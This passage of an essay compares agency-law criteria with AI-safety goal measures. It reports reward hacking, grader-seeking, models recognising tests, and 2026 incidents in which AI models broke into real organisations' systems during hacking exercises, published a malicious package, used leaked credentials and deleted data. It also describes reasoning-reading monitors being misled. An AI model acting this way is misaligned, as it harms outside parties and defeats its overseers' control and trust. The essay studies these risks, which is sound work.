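These disagreements might suggest that the two fields share only the word "agent". The chess program supports this view, since it is an agent in the research sense but acts for nobody. *Agents Aren't Agents* comes close to the same view, arguing that the word encourages people to hold four mistaken beliefs: that an AI agent is their legal agent, that it is more loyal than a human because it has no interests of its own, that liability would make it loyal, and that it owes them a human agent's duties.

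Kolt argues that AI research and agency law face the same long-standing problem. Instructions always leave gaps, and the person who delegates a task can't watch everything a delegate with different goals does to fill them. Economists call the resulting losses and the cost of supervision "agency costs". Kolt cites a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who can't interrupt a fast machine had better be sure they have given it the right purpose. He also cites Stuart Russell's observation that if designers leave something out of an AI system's objective, the system may push it to an extreme. A manager who pays a clerk a bonus for parcels that arrive on time but forgets to mention the budget could end up with the same courier bills as the office with the AI agent.

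The causes differ, however. The clerk overspends to earn the bonus. The manager can change the bonus or dismiss the clerk, but software doesn't fear dismissal. Kolt accepts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on systems that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. *Agents Aren't Agents* accepts that AI agents resemble human representatives more than they resemble earlier digital services. The two sides still disagree about how much of agency law remains useful when the delegate has no pay or job to lose.

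The legal and technical criteria can disagree about loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. The agent finds two identical ones and buys the more expensive one because its seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the developer trained the model to give weight to. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, although the software may have behaved as its developer intended. Riedl and Desai also point to OpenAI's February 2025 specification, which ranks a platform's instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's, whereas a legal agent has to put the principal first. A court has to know who the principal is before it can decide a loyalty claim, while AI researchers can call a system aligned without saying whose goals should take priority.

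Kolt is right that the problem of delegation is the same, but a finding that software is goal-directed can't replace a finding that someone is a legal agent. Zhang and colleagues took the duty to stay within one's authority from agency law and tested software for it, without having to treat the software as a person or measure its goals. Other rules that describe how a good representative behaves, such as disclosing a conflict of interest, could probably be carried over in the same way. Rules that work by threatening the representative with a loss can't be, unless the threat falls on a company that can change the software.

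## Which criteria track the risks of misaligned AI

The threat of damages gives a company a reason to change dangerous software, but the company must first identify it. Goal-directedness seems to be a warning sign, because a system that competently pursues the wrong outcome may work around anyone who tries to correct it. Its reliability as a sign depends on an argument with several disputed steps.

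### From goals to danger

The argument has four premises:

1. The system pursues some outcome and tries another method when one fails.
2. That outcome differs from the one its developers or users intended.
3. The system is capable enough to affect the world outside its own computer.
4. Access, money and freedom from interruption help with almost any outcome, so the system will seek them as instrumental goals.

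If all four are true, people could lose control of a system that nobody designed to be hostile, even if the outcome it pursues is trivial.

Current AI systems may not pursue outcomes consistently enough for this. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls their misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", although it increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and evaluations. But a system can cause harm without lasting goals, and pursuing one objective for a day may be enough.

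An unintended outcome can also be harmless. A shopping agent that gives slightly too much weight to fast delivery only wastes some money. Objectives that leave out something important are more worrying. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes software trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which left the course and circled endlessly because it could score highly that way. Researchers call this reward hacking. The paper cites evidence that it can increase abruptly as models become more capable, because they get better at finding loopholes.

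More capable systems will probably understand better what people want, but they may not act on it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request suggested that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

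Whether a system seeks instrumental goals depends on what they cost it. Suppose an AI agent has to retrieve a file, and success is worth 1. It succeeds 10% of the time if it keeps to the computers it may use, and 60% of the time if it breaks into someone else's. Let c be the cost that its utility function gives to breaking in:

expected utility of keeping to permitted computers = 0.1

expected utility of breaking in = 0.6 − c

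The agent breaks in whenever c, the penalty for breaking in, is below 0.5. If the permitted route worked 90% of the time and the break-in 95%, any penalty above 0.05 would deter it. The premise is therefore most plausible for hard tasks and for systems whose developers gave too little weight to other people's property.

The evidence for this premise was thin for years. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express a wish for wealth or to try to persuade its operator not to switch it off. They warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

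### Features that people hand over

Researchers also connect other features of agency with harm. Chan and colleagues list four that make software more of an agent, especially in combination. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a different four, each with levels from 0 to 5. Several of these features have a rough counterpart in law.

| Feature | Meaning | Nearest legal criterion |
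|---|---|---|
| Underspecification (Chan and colleagues) | Reaches a goal without instructions on how | Discretion |
| Directness of impact (Chan and colleagues) | Affects the world with no person in between | Decisional weight |
| Goal-directedness (Chan and colleagues) | Acts as if built to achieve a measurable objective | Purpose, in criminal law |
| Long-term planning (Chan and colleagues) | Makes decisions that depend on one another over time | None |
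| Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Acts without outside direction or control | Right of control, reversed |
| Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Can change an environment that matters to people | Decisional weight, in part |
| Goal complexity (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Can handle goals with many parts and trade-offs | None |
| Generality (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Works across many kinds of task | None |

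Some of these features describe delegation more than motivation. Chan and colleagues borrow from economists' work on principals and agents, in which a principal hands an agent a task without saying how to do it. In their example, a person compiling a literature review with a search engine chooses the papers, while a more agentic system, given only a topic, decides which papers are relevant and produces the finished document. A lawyer would say the user had given the software wide discretion.

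Autonomy fits agency law less well. At the top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system performs every task without oversight. They consider this undesirable unless developers have tightly limited what the system can do, because the principal loses control. The common-law agency relationship requires that control, so it no longer exists at the level of autonomy where oversight matters most.

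A system with a strong goal can be harmless if its efficacy is low. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the Go-playing program AlphaGo at level 3 for autonomy but only level 1 for efficacy, because it can affect nothing but the game. They put a Waymo driverless car at level 4 for both. They also link goal complexity to the difficulty of checking a system's work. A developer can compare a program's summaries of documents with summaries written by people, but it is much harder to check a program that balances competing aims over several months.

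Long-term planning can also produce effects that nobody delegated. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that a recommender trained to increase engagement over a long period has an incentive to change what its users want, even if the platform asked only for more viewing.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might set a threshold of agency and keep systems above it out of fields such as energy, finance and health care. Such a threshold is difficult to apply because a system's level of agency can change quickly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that tools, memory or a new setting can turn the same underlying model into a very different agent, and they favour reassessing each deployment regularly.

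### What the models did in 2026

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can hack. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a model must break into a fictional target's computer and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems during these exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

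Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It read that someone at the fictional target regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Registering there required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, then found a free email service instead. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies checking new software. One of these systems leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

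The money and the email account were useful to the model only as steps towards the flag, so this is good evidence that a model will pursue instrumental goals and not just talk about them. There is no similar evidence that the models avoided interruption. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task, and some of the models tried to stop.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it realised the accounts were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it could not abort its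 task.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but two of Anthropic's tests weaken this as an excuse. When Anthropic showed the evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they attributed 79% of it to real systems. Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, yet it still acted outside its intended environment about 45% of the time. Telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

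An overriding goal doesn't fully explain this persistence. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own steps followed it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model keeps going because it has already been going. These percentages are rough, partly because Anthropic used language models to classify many of the responses.

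The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem in July. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges, with no known harm. In the most serious instance, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over the maintainer of a real software project as part of its attack.

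In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), UK AISI examined why Mythos 5 had chosen this attack, but was unsure how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. In Anthropic's incident, the model at least stated the relevant rule. It wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an actual attack and not acceptable, then decided that the internet was probably simulated and went ahead.

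### What each criterion would have flagged

The table applies both families of criteria to what Anthropic could have known before its tests began.

| Criterion | Known or knowable beforehand | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated function | The models would do human security testers' work | Weak |
| Discretion | The prompts set no limits on targets or methods | Strong |
| Decisional weight | No person would approve each action | Strong |
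| Right of control | People could stop the tests | None |
| Efficacy | The environment was supposedly isolated | None, unless someone checked the connection |
| MEG for finding the flag | The models were skilled and persistent | Only that they would keep trying |
| MEG for finding the flag within limits | Nobody had tested a task with no permitted solution | Probably strong, with the right test |

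Discretion, a criterion from employment cases, tracks the risk surprisingly well. In its first account of the incidents, Anthropic described the challenge as open-ended, with no prescribed method. A manager who gave a human tester instructions like these for a day's work would be taking a risk. But by this criterion, any model given the same prompt would look equally risky, including one that would have stopped at the first sign that a real company was involved.

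The right of control would have been falsely reassuring, because it exists whether or not anyone uses it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who thinks people have lumped together different kinds of failure. OpenAI's models found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In Martin's view, nobody was monitoring the models in any of these cases. Monitoring matters much more for preventing harm than having the right to intervene.

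An assessment of efficacy would have flagged the AISI tests, where internet access was planned, but not Anthropic's. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a model with intermediate powers is at level 2 in a simulation and level 4 in the physical world. The open internet fits neither category well, since software can act there directly without touching anything physical. Either way, the misconfiguration made the models more dangerous even though the models themselves stayed the same.

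An ordinary goal measure would have shown that the models were good at finding flags, the goal of the exercise. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not detect misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. In a replay of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time.

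Those rates also show why MEG needs a sign for direction. If an investigator treats each run as one choice between respecting the limits and breaking them, with equal stakes, Mythos 5 scores 0.28 bits for respecting the limits and the newer models score 0.12, even though Mythos 5 breaks the limits most often. The plain rate of violations is a better guide here than MEG.

### Did anyone intentionally break in?

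The legal debate started after OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. The models got out through a flaw in the only program that linked them to the outside world. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that they took about 17,000 actions in under two days. A person who did this deliberately would have committed a crime under the CFAA, the hacking statute at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, but the people who ran the test had tried to keep the models contained.

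Cohen and colleagues see a possible route to liability through recklessness. One part of the statute covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to switch off a powerful model's safeguards, tell it to exploit software flaws and leave it with any connection to the internet. But while recklessness is enough for the damage, the access itself must be intentional, and that intent seems to be missing.

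They also cite Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988 without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, notes that Morris wrote and released the program himself. The program was also designed to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its models. Masnick reports a general view that charges are unlikely, because no human decided to break in.

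Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes cases by how far a person directed the software. If a user tells an AI agent to hack someone, the user's own intent is enough. If the instructions are vague, a court may ask whether a break-in was foreseeable and whether the user deliberately avoided finding out. If the software does something that nobody anticipated or authorised, criminal intent is much harder to prove. The 2026 tests don't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the companies told their models to hack but gave them fictional or permitted targets.

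The answer may change as more incidents occur. Alston & Bird's analysis of unexpected behaviour assumes no earlier warnings. After the disclosures of July 2026, a company that tests a similar model without checking its internet connection will find it harder to call the result unforeseeable. Above the Law argues that OpenAI's test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness, because removing safeguards is standard practice in testing hacking skills and OpenAI had meant to contain the model. That defence will also weaken if the standard practice keeps failing.

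In August, the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's assistant as a tool, which ruled out the software itself as the person who accesses a computer. That did little to settle the laboratory cases. Perplexity's customers had asked the assistant to shop for them, but no customer requested these tests. It is easier to say whose tool the model was, since the laboratory built it and wanted the test done, but that doesn't help show that anyone wanted the break-in. Civil claims may be more promising. Alston & Bird reports that a recent California law generally stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability solely because it acted autonomously.

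### What goal measures miss

Two systems can be equally goal-directed but pursue goals with very different risks. For example, MEG would give the same score to a model whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is to get a grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness.

Højmark and colleagues separate these goals by comparing copies of a model that hold opposite beliefs about the grader. They calculate:

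grader gap = rate of the behaviour when only the grader favours it − rate when only the other authority favours it

In the promise-breaking experiment with o3, the gap grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 later. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap on a question of coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

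Using two opposing authorities is important because it makes other explanations for the model's behavior less likely. For example, a model that had only learned that graders like a certain style of code might use that style because it assumed users liked it too, or because the training documents had put it in mind. The method still can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motives close to reward-seeking carry different risks, so the label "reward-seeker" may be too broad.

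Goal measures also miss harm from systems with hardly any goals. The spreadsheet that hides applicants over forty can keep people out of jobs without having a plan. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each recommendation might look unimportant, but the total effect could be large. Testing either system for resistance to correction would reveal nothing alarming.

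Models that recognise tests threaten the measures more directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory would follow their intended goals. In related tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated. Højmark and colleagues quote models that identified a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with the user or developer for that reason. Such a model scores well by acting on what it thinks the test rewards, which is the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

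The Mythos 5 incident shows the opposite danger, because the model treated the real internet as a test and apparently used this belief to justify attacks it might otherwise have avoided. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated can therefore look safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. In Anthropic's simulated replays, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to know what they would do on a real system.

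Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't solve this problem. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read such reasoning after the event, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's explanations led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

### What legal criteria miss

Judge Lin's test for Workday starts from the functions an employer delegated. No one had asked Mythos 5 to publish malicious software or look for cryptocurrency. A lawyer could include these acts by describing the delegated task as "getting the flag by any means", but a description broad enough to cover everything the model might do would not help anyone anticipate a particular act.

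The legal tests can also fail to cover a system that is never released outside a laboratory. Anthropic's internal research model had no customer for whom Anthropic could have been a legal agent, and the people whose accounts the model entered had no relationship with the company. Tort law may help them afterwards, but an agency analysis before the model was tested would have had nothing to examine. This gap matters because laboratories may run their most capable models internally before releasing them.

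Legal verdicts can also depend on a program's architecture. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, for example, depended on whose computer contacted Amazon. A developer could therefore reduce its legal exposure by moving a program to the customer's computer, without making anyone safer.

### Exposure and hazard

There is still a strong case for using the legal criteria to find risk. Anyone with the contract, the prompt and the settings can see how much a system is allowed to decide and whether a person will check its decisions. This doesn't require measuring the model's goals, and the model can't change the result by behaving better when it recognises a test. The criteria also cover harmful software that has no goals, and they often identify a company that can fix it.

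Goal measures are more useful for predicting what a system will do when people block its first route. Mythos 5 tried many email providers before it found one that worked. A safety engineer who knew only how much discretion the prompt allowed might have blocked the first provider and considered the problem solved. Testing how a model behaves when no permitted solution exists gives better evidence of whether it will stop or look for another route.

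Delegation is mainly a guide to *exposure*, meaning how many chances a system has to do damage. Goal-directedness is one source of *hazard*, the tendency to do damage when there is a chance. A simple calculation combines them:

expected harm = number of opportunities × chance of a harmful act at each × average harm per act

The numbers in this table are invented.

| System | Opportunities | Chance of a harmful act | Harm per act | Expected harm |
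|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring screener with no goal | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Persistent hacking model, isolated | 0 | 20% | 500 | 0 |
| The same model, connected by mistake | 100 | 20% | 500 | 10,000 |

The screener and the connected hacking model do equal harm, but for different reasons. Testing the screener for hidden goals would waste money, and its vendor should check its decisions for bias instead. The cheapest protection against the hacking model is to give it no opportunities to do harm. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

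The calculation treats exposure as something people set in advance, but that assumption fails for the most capable systems. OpenAI's models used one narrow link to the outside world to gain access to another company's computers. Mythos 5 used one set of leaked credentials to reach a database that nobody had connected to the test. A persistent system can therefore add to its own opportunities, which the screener can't do however many applicants it rejects. A developer who counts only the access it has granted a persistent system will underestimate the risk.
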